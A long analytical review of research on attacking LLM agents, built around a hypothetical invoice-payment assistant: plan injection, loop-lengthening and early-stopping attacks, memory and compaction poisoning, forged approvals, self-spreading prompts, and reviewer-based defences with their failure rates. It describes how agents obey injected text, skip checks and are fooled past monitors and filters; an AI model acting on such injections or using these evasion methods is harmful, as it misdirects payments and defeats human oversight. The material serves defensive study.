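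Wang also suggests that concrete tasks are harder to attack, because attacks on Qwen-Plus succeeded least often in travel planning, which has fixed dates and budgets. On GPT-5, however, travel planning had the highest success rate, between 90% and 100% for each attack. GPT-5's critic also rejected half of the clean travel plans, so the high rate may reflect the critic's behavior more than the planner's.

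### Is the plan a weaker point than a tool result?

*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026), apparently by the same author, reports that attacks that inserted steps into the plan succeeded in 48.3% of runs, while attacks that poisoned tool results succeeded in 1.8%. In each run, the agent wrote a plan, reviewed it and revised it, and the program continued regardless of what the review found. Judge models then read the final plan and decided whether the attacker's goal had been achieved.

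One attacker inserted a malicious step directly into the plan, and a program reinserted it after every revision, so the model could not remove it for good. The other could only add text to a tool result, and if the model did not respond by writing a malicious step itself, the attack failed for that revision. The 27-fold difference in success rates therefore reflects the attackers' access as well as how readily the model acts on each kind of text.

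The repeated insertion also undermines the related claim that revising a plan doesn't remove an injection. Wang followed 217 runs through ten rounds of review and found that none settled on a clean plan. But the program restored the malicious step each time, so probably no run could have settled on one.

The 48.3% and 1.8% success rates also come from different sets of runs. The tool-result rate reflects only two successes in 110 runs, on three models and ten tasks. The plan rate combines results from commercial and open-weight models, and the paper gives its number of runs as 203 in one table and 723 in another. Success also depended heavily on how the attacker presented the step. Inserted steps with a note justifying them succeeded in 72.4% of runs, while steps that openly replaced the user's goal succeeded in only 4.2%, close to the rate for tool results.

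*PlanFlip* also tested goal substitution, as one of four attacks, and reported a 90% success rate on GPT-5. Wang's explanation for a low success rate on another set of tasks is that the model reviewing the plan easily spots a changed goal. But *PlanFlip* counts the attack as successful when the reviewer spots the change. The papers used different models and different ways of inserting the text, but much of the contradiction may come from the scoring.

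On tasks from AgentDojo, the simulated office environment that Hofer and colleagues used, poisoned tool results succeeded in 12.3% of runs. Plan insertions succeeded in 56.2% overall, about five times as often, down from the earlier factor of 27. Goal substitution succeeded in 14.3%, only slightly more often than poisoned tool results.

The tool-result attacks used four fixed templates, including ones that presented the command as a system update or a clarification from the user. An attacker who adapts the text to the task could therefore exceed both 1.8% and 12.3%. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, linked injections worked far better on GPT-5.1 than a single fixed message.

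A fairer test would let both attackers write once, or let both write at every step, using the same models and tasks. Patlan and colleagues came closer to this. They compared one plan edit with one poisoned page and with poisoned pages throughout, and each attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on unprotected agents. Their GPT-4o agents followed instructions in web pages much more often than the 2026 models in Wang's tests did. Newer models may have learned to resist malicious instructions in tool results but not in their own plans, which would widen the gap between the two attacks, but neither paper tested this directly.

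The attacker behind the 1.8% and 12.3% figures had the kind of access that the sender of an invoice has. To get the other attacker's results, the sender would have to break into the program that stores the plan and rewrite the plan after every revision.

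## Can an attacker keep the loop running, or end it too soon?

An attacker can change how much of the plan the assistant carries out without changing the plan itself. If the assistant keeps rechecking the same invoices, the company pays for every extra call to the model. If it stops before step 3, nobody compares the bank accounts.

### How a loop decides that it has finished

*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three stopping rules. Under the first, the program asks the model whether the task is complete, as Auto-GPT does. Under the second, the program looks for a sign in the model's output, usually a reply without a tool call. Codex stops this way. The third rule relies on a check outside the model: a passing unit test, a match with a known answer, or a person's approval. Xu and colleagues say the vast majority of production systems use one of the first two rules, but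 they give no count.

Under the first two rules, the model decides when to stop, either by writing "finished" or by making no further tool call. It decides after reading the whole context, including the invoices, so a sentence in an invoice can influence the decision under either rule. A unit test gives the same result whatever the invoice says, as long as the attacker can't change the test or the files it checks. Human approval still depends on the model if the person reads only the model's summary.

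### From repeated actions to termination poisoning

Early agents often got stuck without any attacker, repeating an action until the program's step limit ended the run. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to make this happen more often, an attack they called malfunction amplification. They tested 144 cases in an emulator, where a language model made up the tool results. Agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo failed in 15.3% of cases without the attack and in 59.4% when the request ended with a command to keep repeating the previous action. On GPT-4, the failure rate rose from 9.1% to 32.1%.

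In those tests the command was in the user's own request. Zhang and colleagues also built two working agents, one for email and one for spreadsheets. When the command was in the user's request, the attack succeeded in 90% of cases on the email agent and 85% on the spreadsheet agent, but these rates fell to 20% and 0% when the command was in an email or a data file. So an outsider who could only send the user content, such as an invoice, would rarely have succeeded, at least with a bare command unrelated to the task.

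Termination poisoning, as Xu and colleagues call their attack, gives the model a reason to continue. They wrote ten kinds of text, in four groups:

- False progress reports claim that the work is only partly complete, or that another phase remains.
- Appeals to human biases cite an official rule, the effort already spent, or what experts would do.
- Changes to the task's structure demand checks of earlier checks, or make subtasks depend on each other in a circle.
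- False rewards praise the agent for continuing or give its work a score that it should improve.

If a task takes T steps without an attack and T′ steps with one, the attack succeeds when

T′ > αT,

where α is a threshold greater than 1. Xu and colleagues set α to 2 when they measured success rates, so a five-step task had to take more than ten steps. The run need not go on forever, and the answer need not be wrong. In two of their three detailed examples, the agent eventually gave the same answer as in the comparison run. In the third, it picked a different explosion from the one in the comparison run and so named a different nuclear test. One example can't show that the attack caused this, but extra searching can lead an agent astray as well as waste money.

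The experiments ran eight models in a ReAct loop with simulated tools on 60 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires several steps and tools. Without being adjusted to the model, the ten kinds of text made runs 2.33 times as long on average. GPT-4o-mini's runs became 3.50 times as long, and GLM-5's only 1.31 times. Some texts shortened runs instead. Circular subtasks, for example, cut Kimi K2 Thinking's runs to 0.89 of their normal length.

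Xu and colleagues then wrote a program, also called LoopTrap, that tailors the text to its target. It first sends the agent four trivial questions, each with and without an injected instruction, to measure which kind of pressure adds the most steps. It then generates several texts for the real task, tries the most promising one, and revises it if it fails. Successful texts become templates for later attacks. The tailored texts lengthened runs by an average factor of 3.57, ranging from 2.49 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.31 on Gemini 3 Pro, with a peak of 25.

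The improvement from 2.33 to 3.57 overstates the value of tailoring, because the first number includes all the texts that worked badly. The best fixed text for each model gave 2.61. The fixed texts could also have been better. One referred to the task by its file number in the benchmark, which made the text easy for the agent to ignore.

Tailoring the text also requires more access than an attacker gets by sending an invoice. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker can't watch the victim's run, but LoopTrap revises its texts using a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, so a real attacker would need a similar agent to practise on. LoopTrap reportedly succeeded at least once on 86.3% of model-and-task pairs within 20 rounds, and on 79% within five, with up to three attempts per round.

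The simulated tools may have lengthened some runs too. In one task, the agent had to find which two countries in ASEAN, an association of Southeast Asian states, had the capitals furthest apart. It normally needed six steps, but took 24 when a tailored text told it to work out the distance between every pair of capitals and confirm the results in several sources. For most of those steps, it searched one website after another for a table of distances, but the simulated pages never contained one. A real website might have ended the search sooner, while broken links and access restrictions might have prolonged it.

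### Why checkable tasks resist better

A text posing as an official rule lengthened technology tasks by a factor of 3.58 but mathematics tasks by a factor of only 1.68. Xu and colleagues think an agent can check a mathematical result against an objective criterion, which leaves less room to claim that the work is unfinished. A history question may also have one right answer, but the agent can't settle it by calculation. It can always consult another source, so a demand for more sources seems reasonable.

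The results fit this explanation only loosely. Xu and colleagues list scientific research among the vulnerable, open-ended tasks, yet praise lengthened science tasks by a factor of only 1.68, compared with 3.71 for history tasks. Each category had only eight to ten tasks. Still, the distinction is useful for the invoice assistant. Comparing two account numbers has an obvious end, but an instruction to "make sure the supplier is reliable" could justify any number of searches.

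### What the extra steps cost

The number of steps can understate the cost, because the model reads the earlier text again at each step. Suppose the context starts with B tokens and every step adds a tokens. Over n calls, the model reads

nB + a × n(n − 1)/2

tokens. When the history is much longer than the starting text, the second term dominates and the total grows roughly with the square of n. Making a run 3.57 times as long would then multiply the tokens by 3.57², or nearly 13.

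Xu and colleagues report a factor of only 3.93. A long starting text could explain part of the gap, because its contribution to the total grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The table compares a run of five steps with one of 18, about 3.57 times as long.

| Starting text | Tokens read in 5 steps | Tokens read in 18 steps | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long as one step's addition | 15a | 171a | 11.4 |
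| 10 times as long | 60a | 333a | 5.55 |
| 50 times as long | 260a | 1,053a | 4.05 |

A figure as low as 3.93 would require the starting text to be more than 50 times as long as what each step adds, which seems unlikely for a simple test agent. Other possible explanations are that the program shortened the history, that later steps added less text, or that the researchers counted each token only once, when it first appeared.

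Xu and colleagues report step and token factors for six attack methods on eight models. In all 48 cases, the token factor is 1.10 times the step factor, allowing for rounding. If the model reread a growing history, this ratio should be higher for longer runs. Separate measurements on eight models would also be unlikely to agree so closely. The token factors may have come from the step counts by a fixed conversion, so the 3.93 figure is poor evidence of how many tokens rereading adds.

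In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured token use in a working installation of OpenClaw, an agent that users can extend with downloadable skills. They installed a malicious skill that made the agent complete several rounds of a pointless verification procedure before it returned the requested data. Each round required a long list of numbers, and a mistake meant repeating the round. The median number of input tokens per run was 2.74 to 16.40 times that of normal requests, depending on the model and the version of the attack. Dong and colleagues attribute part of the increase to the model rereading the history each turn, but they don't separate this from the other causes. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, so the bill may rise more slowly than the token count.

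Some agents wrote a short script to produce the numbers, which reduced the cost but didn't end the procedure. Whether a user would notice depends on the interface. A chat window may show every tool call, a terminal may show only progress messages written as the skill instructs, and a scheduled run may show nothing.

A malicious tool can keep the loop running even if the model judges its progress correctly. OpenClaw's agent didn't yet have the data, so the task really was unfinished. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of procedure on six models in a simulator. On one set of tasks, Llama 3.3 70B wrote an average of 81,830 tokens per request instead of 260, and still completed 96.2% of the tasks. The simulator limited each reply to 16,384 tokens, but five replies were enough to reach that total. The largest increase was 658-fold, on Mistral Large, partly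 because its normal runs used only 87 output tokens. These increases exclude the text the models read, so they can't be compared with those from OpenClaw.

### Stopping too soon

An attacker who wants the fraudulent invoice paid would rather shorten the run. The invoice could contain a note that the accounts department has already compared it with the order. If the model treats the note as true, it may mark step 3 as done and go straight to the payment.

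Bappy and colleagues found skipped steps in 56 recorded runs (38.1%), none of which involved an attacker. They selected types of error that they thought an attacker could trigger, so the figure makes the attack plausible but doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

They tested the attack separately in their ten-agent pipeline, where the planner passed on false signals that the task was complete. It succeeded in 81–86% of runs, depending on the model, with success defined as the agents following less than half of the plan. Agents also skip steps without an attack, so some of these runs might have counted as successes anyway, and the rate in clean runs would show how many. The attacker also needed to influence the planner's messages, which the sender of an invoice normally can't do. Neither result shows how often a sentence in a tool's output would make an agent stop early.

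Forced early stopping also weakens the pipeline's defences. The attack prevented later agents from running, so it could bypass the reviewer and the critic.

### Step limits, budgets and outside tests

A step limit guarantees that the run ends, but a limit that suits one task may be too high or too low for another. Suppose the invoice assistant needs one call to search the mailbox, one to open the attachments, two for each invoice and one to ask for approval. It then needs 9 steps in a quiet month with three invoices and 83 in a busy month with forty. A limit of 90 lets the busy month's run finish, but it also lets an attacker make the quiet month's run ten times as long. If the history accounts for most of the tokens, that run could use about 100 times as many. A limit of 20 would prevent this, but it would stop the busy month's run before the assistant had looked up half the orders.

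The program could instead set the limit after counting the invoices, although anyone who can send more messages can then raise the limit. The program could also stop when the agent repeats an action. That would catch the crude loops of 2024, but it would miss the agent looking for distances between capitals, which kept changing its searches and websites. An agent that isn't under attack may also need to repeat an action, such as checking whether a slow file transfer has finished.

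A budget measures cost more directly. It has to cover the whole run, since a limit on each reply didn't stop the attack by Zhou and colleagues. It also has to include input tokens, which made up much of the cost in OpenClaw. A separate budget for each task is safer than one for the whole account, because a single poisoned task could use up a shared budget and block everyone else's work.

Long legitimate tasks can run out of budget too. The program would then have to save the partial results or pay for the same work again. It could ask the clerk for more money, but if the request includes the model's estimate of its progress, an injected claim that the work is "92% complete" may persuade the clerk as well. None of these studies measured how many legitimate long tasks a given limit would interrupt, so they provide no basis for choosing a limit.

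Neither a step limit nor a budget prevents early stopping, because a run that skips half its steps stays within both. A completion test outside the model can help prevent both early stopping and endless loops. For the invoice assistant, ordinary code could check the tool log to confirm that each invoice has an order lookup, a comparison of account numbers, and either a draft payment or a warning to the clerk. The program would stop as soon as the test passes, and not before, regardless of the model's output. Code must also compare the account numbers, or the model could record a match that doesn't exist.

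Someone has to write such a test in advance, and many long tasks, such as open-ended research, have no clear condition to test. On a large software project, running all the tests after every step could take a long time. The program also still needs a limit, because a test may never pass, for example if an invoice has no matching order and the developer forgot to allow for that. A tool that withholds its result, like the malicious OpenClaw skill, would keep the test from passing until the tool's procedure ended or the budget ran out.

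Xu and colleagues propose an isolated component that checks progress against objective criteria before the agent may continue. They haven't tested it against an attacker who knows how it works. If that component is another language model reading the same invoices, the sender can try to mislead it too.

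## How does an injection reach later sessions and other agents?

A budget or a completion test ends the run, but any text the assistant has saved remains. Suppose the invoice assistant saves a note that a supplier has a "new bank account, confirmed by accounts", a claim it took from a fraudulent invoice. The note is back in the context next month, even if the fraudster sends nothing then.

### The memory cycle

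Agent memory works in four steps. After a task, the program or the model writes down something worth keeping, such as the whole exchange, a summary or a lesson. The program stores this record in a database. When a new request arrives, the program retrieves the records that best match the request, usually by similarity of meaning. It then adds them to the context, and the model reuses them as facts or examples.

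Retrieval selects records by topic, regardless of whether they are true, so it returns the note about the bank account for every request about that supplier. It doesn't return the invoice, or the order that shows the old account number, so next month the model sees only a note from the assistant's own records.

In an attack called SpAIware, researchers used indirect prompt injection to write false entries into ChatGPT's long-term memory. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI took more than two months to fix the flaw.

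### When the context grows too long

Within a single long session, an injection can also outlast the text it came from. When a conversation nears the model's length limit, the program has a model summarise it, drops the original and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each later compaction works on the previous summary and can only lose more information. If the first summary omits the source of a claim, later ones can't restore that source.

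Codex's summary is meant to include key decisions, constraints and user preferences, according to the instructions reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026). An attacker can disguise an injection as one of these.

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026), from the security company Pixee, tests the summarising code and prompts of nine open-source coding agents. Before summarising, five of the agents join the conversation into one string, with a text label before each message to show who sent it. They don't neutralise such labels inside files or web pages, so anyone whose page the agent reads can put the user's label in front of an invented approval. In these five, the summary recorded the approval as the user's standing instruction in 87–100% of runs. The other four, including Codex and Gemini CLI, keep each message's role in a separate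 field that a web page can't alter, and their rate was zero.

Each agent had only 15 runs, but the gap is far too wide to be chance. The label accounted for most of the effect. On an agent called pi, the same kind of text was taken for the user's in 87% of cases with the label and 6% without. Typed tags had mixed effects in the experiments on forged reasoning, but here the program makes the typed label identical to the real one. The direct fix is to neutralise the labels before joining the messages.

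Compacting the conversation again didn't help. In each of five rounds, pi's summaries attributed the text to the user in 67% of runs. A new agent that received the summary ran the attacker's script in five of five runs when the history was up to 26,000 tokens long, but in only two of five when it was 112,000 or longer. At both 26,000 and 263,000 tokens, a genuine approval from the user worked as often as the forged one, so the drop probably reflects more caution about running scripts in general, not an ability to spot the forgery.

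Dabirsiaghi also ran the attack on the complete pi program. The script ran in about half of the sessions with the forged line and in none without it. When pi had already examined the script and objected to it, the objection could remain in the summary and stop the attack. A version that tried to steal passwords never succeeded.

Even if the summariser knows who wrote each message, the program has to give the summary a role. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and all of them put the summary back into the conversation as a user message. This is compatible with Dabirsiaghi's zero for Codex, which measures whether the summary attributes the attacker's text to the user, not which role the summary is given.

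The summary's message role matters if a separate guard program reads the latest user message to decide what the agent may do. After compaction, the guard treats the model's summary as the user's request. Fei and colleagues tested this with a case much like the bank-account fraud. The user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number but no instructions to the agent. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent.

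The guard allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% or 59% of cases when it read the summary, depending on which model wrote the permissions, and in none when it read the user's own messages. With permissions based on the summary, an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini made the transfer in 33 of 80 runs.

The models that wrote the summaries were good at spotting commands. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 flagged an injected instruction in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address. They rarely flagged an account number that appeared as ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't fully solve this. Let p_L be the probability that a system accepts an account number from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. If the system can judge only by the text, then

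p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of texts. If forged notices look exactly like real ones, the distance is zero and the system accepts both equally often. An honest landlord's notice doesn't contain commands addressed to the model, so a model can learn to flag such commands.

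Fei and colleagues get around the limit by giving the guard the user's messages word for word, with a cryptographic tag the program adds when each message arrives. This protects an account number that the user has stated. But the clerk's request contains no account numbers, because the assistant is supposed to take them from the invoices. In that case, the guard would have to know who really sent each invoice.

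Compaction can also create a false record of permission without an attacker. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user's report that a summary presented the assistant's plan as something the user had authorised.

### Getting a false record into long-term memory

A compaction summary normally affects one session, while a record in long-term memory can affect every later task that retrieves it. The kind of access an attacker needs to plant such a record varies widely. The attack in *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs one message. MINJA, described in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), needs a series of requests that an ordinary user could make. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) planted records on the cryptocurrency platform ElizaOS both through a chat message and by editing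 a database. FARMA, designed by Karamchandani and colleagues, requires permission to write to the memory store.

| Attack | Access | Models | False record stored | Attack success | Legitimate records in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecMEM | One message, plus the weights of the agent's model | Mainly Qwen2.5-7B | Not reported; retrieved for 46.5% of later requests on the topic | 35.6% on one memory system, 18.1% on another | Yes |
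| MINJA | Repeated requests to an agent whose users share one memory | GPT-4, GPT-4o | 98.2% | 76.8% | Yes |
| ElizaOS study | A chat message or a database edit; in the benchmark, the researchers inserted the record | Benchmark: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 | Assumed in the benchmark | 55.1% on the strongest model | Yes, in the live agent |
| FARMA | Write access to the store | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B | Assumed | 100% on medical records, about 50% on two other tasks | None described |

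These models are all old now, so the rates are better evidence of how the attacks work than of the risk to current agents.

An ElizaOS agent keeps one history for all its users and platforms. Patlan and colleagues sent an agent a Discord message containing invented history, formatted like the agent's own records, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. Later, a user on X asked it to transfer cryptocurrency. ElizaOS retrieved the invented history, and the agent sent the coins to the attacker's wallet on a test network. Tags around outside text had stopped a plain injection on X, but not this one, because the invented history came from the agent's own database.

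In their benchmark, Patlan and colleagues put the false record directly into the text that the model received as retrieved memory. On the strongest model, this succeeded in 55.1% of cases, while injections in tool results almost never worked. But the model always received the false record, whereas in a real memory store the record would first have to be retrieved ahead of others.

Tian and colleagues measured the two steps separately. The overall success rate is the share of requests for which the program retrieves the record, multiplied by the share of those in which the record then works:

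0.465 × 0.766 ≈ 0.356.

The message in InjecMEM has two parts. The first is a long list of common words on a topic, such as symptoms and treatments, which gets the stored record retrieved for many different health questions. The second is a short string, optimised using the model's weights, that makes the model give a fixed reply. In the tests the reply was an insult, so the results don't show whether the attack could get an agent to make a payment.

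The program also retrieved the record less often as the memory filled up, from 61.4% of the first questions on the topic to 35.4% of the first 50. The 46.5% in the calculation seems to be an average of the rates for the first question, the first 10 and the first 50. At the 35.4% rate, the attack would succeed about 27% of the time over 50 questions. A string optimised on the 7B model failed completely on the 3B and 14B versions, although optimising on two sizes together improved this. The string also has to be stored word for word, and Tian and colleagues didn't test systems that rewrite or summarise messages before storing them.

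MINJA doesn't need the weights, because the agent writes the false record itself. In one test, the attacker wanted a medical agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. The attacker asked an ordinary question about A and added that A's data was now stored under B. The agent repeated this in its reasoning, and the program stored the question and the reasoning together. The attacker then made similar requests with shorter and shorter explanations. The agent kept retrieving its earlier records as examples, and eventually it supplied the false link even when the attacker gave no explanation. The resulting records pair normal questions with false reasoning, and they closely match the questions a victim would ask.

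Legitimate records weakened the attack substantially in only one of three settings. When the number of ordinary requests rose from 25 to 100, the attack success rate on one hospital database fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. On another hospital database it fell from 95.6% to 88.9%, and in a simulated shop it hardly changed. Dong and colleagues suggest that the first database saw the larger drop because questions to it are short and similar, which makes false records harder to retrieve for a given victim. Requests about invoices are probably similar to each other too. But an assistant that had worked for months would have handled far more than 100 requests, and the experiment didn't test that many.

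The sender of an invoice can't make requests to the assistant, so MINJA is more of a threat from a colleague or another customer of the same service. A more likely route for the sender is an email that the program logs in memory with the rest of the exchange. Tian and colleagues describe a similar attack through a compromised email tool but didn't measure how well it works.

### A record of a check that never happened

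In FARMA's false records, data from a certain source has already passed every check at an earlier stage. The agent reads this as part of its own log and skips the check, which would be reasonable if the record were true. In the accounts department, the false record might be of someone verifying a supplier's bank details. The records contain no commands, so a filter that looks for commands won't catch them, and a model that refuses to skip checks may still not repeat one that its log shows as done. Forged reasoning in a tool result works in a similar way, but a false memory can be in place before the task starts.

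The attacker first writes three such records, then ten more that cite the earlier ones as precedent. The extra records make the program more likely to retrieve at least one forged record. They also defeat A-MemGuard, a defence that discards records disagreeing with the majority, because the forged records become the majority.

In the medical test, the agent had to choose between importing patient data directly and validating it first. FARMA made it skip the validation in all 50 trials on each of the three models. The attack succeeded 52% of the time against a question-answering agent and 48% of the time against a shopping agent. Those agents could also use search results or product listings as evidence.

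The comparison favoured the attack. The runs without an attack started with an empty memory, and the paper describes no legitimate records in the attacked memory. Accurate records of checks that had found errors might have made the agent more careful. An empty memory is also a poor control for the effect of the lie, because true records of successful checks could also have led the agent to skip the validation.

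Karamchandani and colleagues also built a defence called SENTINEL, which examines records before they enter the memory. It has a keyword filter, source labels, a minimum trust level for sources, a screen for suspicious patterns, and a component called the Reasoning Guard.

The source labels failed against FARMA. SENTINEL trusts records from the agent and gives outside sources a distrust score. But whoever wrote a record could also fill in its source, so the attacker labelled the false records as the agent's own and marked them as verified. They passed with a distrust score of zero. Labels can work only if a program the attacker can't control assigns them, and if a note inherits the label of the invoice it came from.

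The Reasoning Guard gives each record a forgery score,

F = 0.2 × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅),

and rejects it if F exceeds 0.5. Each signal lies between 0 and 1, so at least three must fire. They look for:

- a claim to be internal reasoning in a record from outside
- a claim of more earlier runs than the store contains
- many stock phrases about established practice
- a perfect record over a large number of runs
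- a typical opening phrase

SENTINEL reduced FARMA's success rate to 0% on the medical and shopping tasks and 6% on question answering. It rejected none of 326 harmless records. Without the Reasoning Guard, the success rate on the medical task went back to 100%.

However, Karamchandani and colleagues compiled the list of stock phrases from FARMA's templates, and an attacker can choose different words. The guard gave no significant protection against a version of FARMA that paraphrased its records to avoid the known patterns. A protected log of tool calls would be a safer record of which checks took place.

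### From one agent to another

An injection can also spread when one agent's output becomes part of another agent's prompt. Greshake and colleagues warned of an email worm in 2023, and Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated one, Morris II, in 2024. They tested it on email assistants that retrieve old messages when drafting a reply. The malicious email made the model copy the injection into its reply, which carried it to the next assistant. In the same year, Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* showed self-copying prompts passing between agents within one multi-agent system.

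Whether such a prompt spreads widely depends on how many other agents each compromised agent compromises. Let c be the average number of agents that read its output, and p the probability that each of them becomes compromised and passes the injection on. Then

R = c × p,

and the outbreak grows on average only if R is greater than 1. If c is 5 and p is 10%, R is 0.5. One compromised agent then leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) = 2 compromised agents in total, including itself. If c is 20, R is 2, and the number of newly compromised agents doubles with each round until few vulnerable ones are left. Even then, an outbreak may die out early by chance.

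The probability p is lower than an ordinary attack success rate because the injection has to enter the next agent's context, make the model follow it, and appear in the output intact enough to work again. InjecMEM's 35.6% covers only the first two steps. If, hypothetically, half of those successes also produced a working copy, p would be about 18%, and a compromised agent would need at least six readers for R to exceed 1. A mixture of models would lower p further, since many optimised strings work only on the models they were made for. A filter that misses some injections can therefore still stop an outbreak by pushing R below 1, though it won't protect every agent.

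The attack on ElizaOS reached other users without any copying, because they all shared one poisoned history. The harm from poisoning a shared memory like this depends on how many people use it, not on R.

Coding agents that delegate work give an injection another route. In 78 transcripts from Claude Code, Fei and colleagues found that the main agent wrote a sub-agent's first prompt and the program delivered it as a user message. If the main agent has accepted an attacker's claim, it can therefore pass the claim on with the apparent authority of the user. The sub-agent's report can also carry text back to the main agent. Fei and colleagues leave tests of this route to future work. None of these studies of memory and compaction measured R.

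The invoice assistant writes only to the clerk, so c is close to zero unless the assistant shares its memory with others. If the company let it answer suppliers by email, and the suppliers used similar assistants to read their mail, c would rise with every supplier it wrote to.

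## Does it help if the model reviews its own plan?

Many planning loops already include a review step that could catch an injection before it leads to a payment or a saved note. Developers added this step to improve performance rather than security, because models often do better at a task if they criticise their own work and try again. Shinn and colleagues, for example, built Reflexion to complete more tasks.

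*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) contains a typical review prompt. The model checks whether each action's preconditions hold and works out the resulting state. It then concludes that the plan is correct, is wrong, or doesn't reach the goal. The model isn't told to check who added a step. A fourth payment of £1,900 could therefore pass, because the invoice assistant has an amount and an account number and can draft payments.

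The reviewer usually also reads the context that misled the planner. In the bank-account fraud, that context includes the note "new bank account confirmed by accounts", which gives even a careful reviewer a reason to approve the payment. Other attacks don't show up in the context. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious tool server that reports success while it opens a reverse shell. Only a trace of what the server did reveals the attack, so a reviewer reading the server's reply would see nothing wrong.

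Reviewers do better when their prompt tells them what to look for. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), an agent summarising a text leaked a secret token because the injection presented the token as a routine checksum. A separate detection pass, with a prompt that described such leaks, caught what the agent had missed. Giving the agent itself an equally detailed policy also prevented the leak. But when the researchers removed the words "in any form" and listed only specific behaviours, the leak rate went back up to 39 of 80 runs. The tests didn't include attackers who try to hide the injection from the detector.

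### Noticing the attack and stopping the run

Self-review blocks an attack only if the reviewer notices it and the program then stops. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, the September 2026 study that compared plan edits with poisoned tool results, Wang tested these two conditions separately. In one setting, the program logged the reviewer's warning and continued with the next revision. In the other, any warning ended the run. Both settings used the same models, tasks and attacks.

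| Test | Attack success, warnings only logged | Attack success, warnings stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled set, including open-weight models | 48.3% | 10.8% |
| Five closed models, 50 tasks | 26.4–58.0% | 0–2.0% |
| Four of those models, 200 tasks | 43.7–83.0% | 0.1–1.0% |
| The fifth, Grok-4.3, 200 tasks | 62.2% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, AgentDojo tasks | 47.3% | 2.5% |
| Grok-4, AgentDojo tasks | 76.8% | 47.3% |

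The reviewers evidently detected most of the attacks on most of the closed models, but the program had not been acting on their results. Wang attributes the remaining 10.8% in the pooled set to open-weight models whose reviews never triggered a stop.

Wang attributes the results for Grok-4.3 and Grok-4 to verdicts that the program couldn't parse, for example because the reviewer hedged. The program was supposed to stop if the reviewer gave a warning, but it registered no warning in 87% of Grok-4.3's runs on the larger test. The main results don't include the text of the reviews, so they don't show whether the program failed to read a warning or the reviewer approved the plan.

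If the verdicts were unreadable, much of the damage came from the program treating a missing verdict as permission to continue. The program could require verdicts in a fixed format and stop if one is missing. Wang instead tried having a small language model read the critiques. On deliberately ambiguous critiques, keyword rules let 15.0% of attacks through, the small model 2.6%, and the same model trained for this 0.7%. However, the critiques were synthetic, and on one type the trained model stopped every harmless task.

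Wang also compared five kinds of agent loop. One of them, Tree of Thoughts, has the model explore several plans and pick the best. AutoGen, like LangChain, is a toolkit for building agents.

| Loop | Warnings only logged | Warnings stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50% | Not reported |
| Reflexion | 64% | Not reported |
| Tree of Thoughts | 65% | Not reported |
| AutoGen (simulated) | 74% | 24% |
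| LangChain (simulated) | 83% | 31% |

None of the five toolkits stops on a safety warning by default. In AutoGen, a critic's comments join the conversation, and the run ends when a message contains an agreed word or the program reaches a limit. A developer can add code that ends the run on a warning. Wang read the code of one old version of each toolkit and imitated it, so the last two rows measure imitations of old versions rather than the toolkits themselves. The 24% and 31% are also far above the 0–0.9% that the same three models had in the 50-task test, which suggests that the review prompt or the verdict format matters a lot.

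The program counts a stopped run as a failed attack, but these rates don't show that the user's task fails too. Anyone who wanted to disrupt the accounts department could send an invoice with an obvious injection and end the run before the assistant had drafted any payments.

The reviewers of the five closed models also wrongly stopped 4 of 250 runs (1.6%) on 50 harmless tasks. All four plans contained cautious wording, such as an instruction to verify the user's permission first. The invoice assistant's plan ends with a request for approval, so it may be more prone to false alarms than the average task. False-alarm rates also depend on the reviewer and the question it answers. In *PlanFlip*, where the critic judged whether the plan still fitted the goal, GPT-5's critic objected to about 18% of the clean runs.

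A warning that doesn't stop the run can help the attacker. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), a monitor caught 93–100% of the injections in the affected tests and inserted into the context a reminder that quoted the injected text. Small models sometimes treated the quotation as their latest instruction. On Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate rose from 13% to 29%.

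### What the formula gets wrong

Wang sums up the argument in a lower bound on the attack success rate:

success ≥ 1 − p(detect) × p(stop).

Here p(detect) is the chance that the reviewer notices the attack, which Wang puts at 0.71, and p(stop) is the chance that the program then stops. If the program only logs warnings, p(stop) is about zero and the attack should almost always succeed. The measured rate was 48.3%. Wang explains the difference by saying that the model occasionally stops by itself or gives up on the task. But to bring the bound down to 48.3%, p(stop) would have to be

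(1 − 0.483) / 0.71 ≈ 0.73,

which is nowhere near zero.

When p(stop) = 1, the lower bound on the attack success rate is 29%. The measured rate was 10.8%, below that bound, though Wang lists it as a confirmation.

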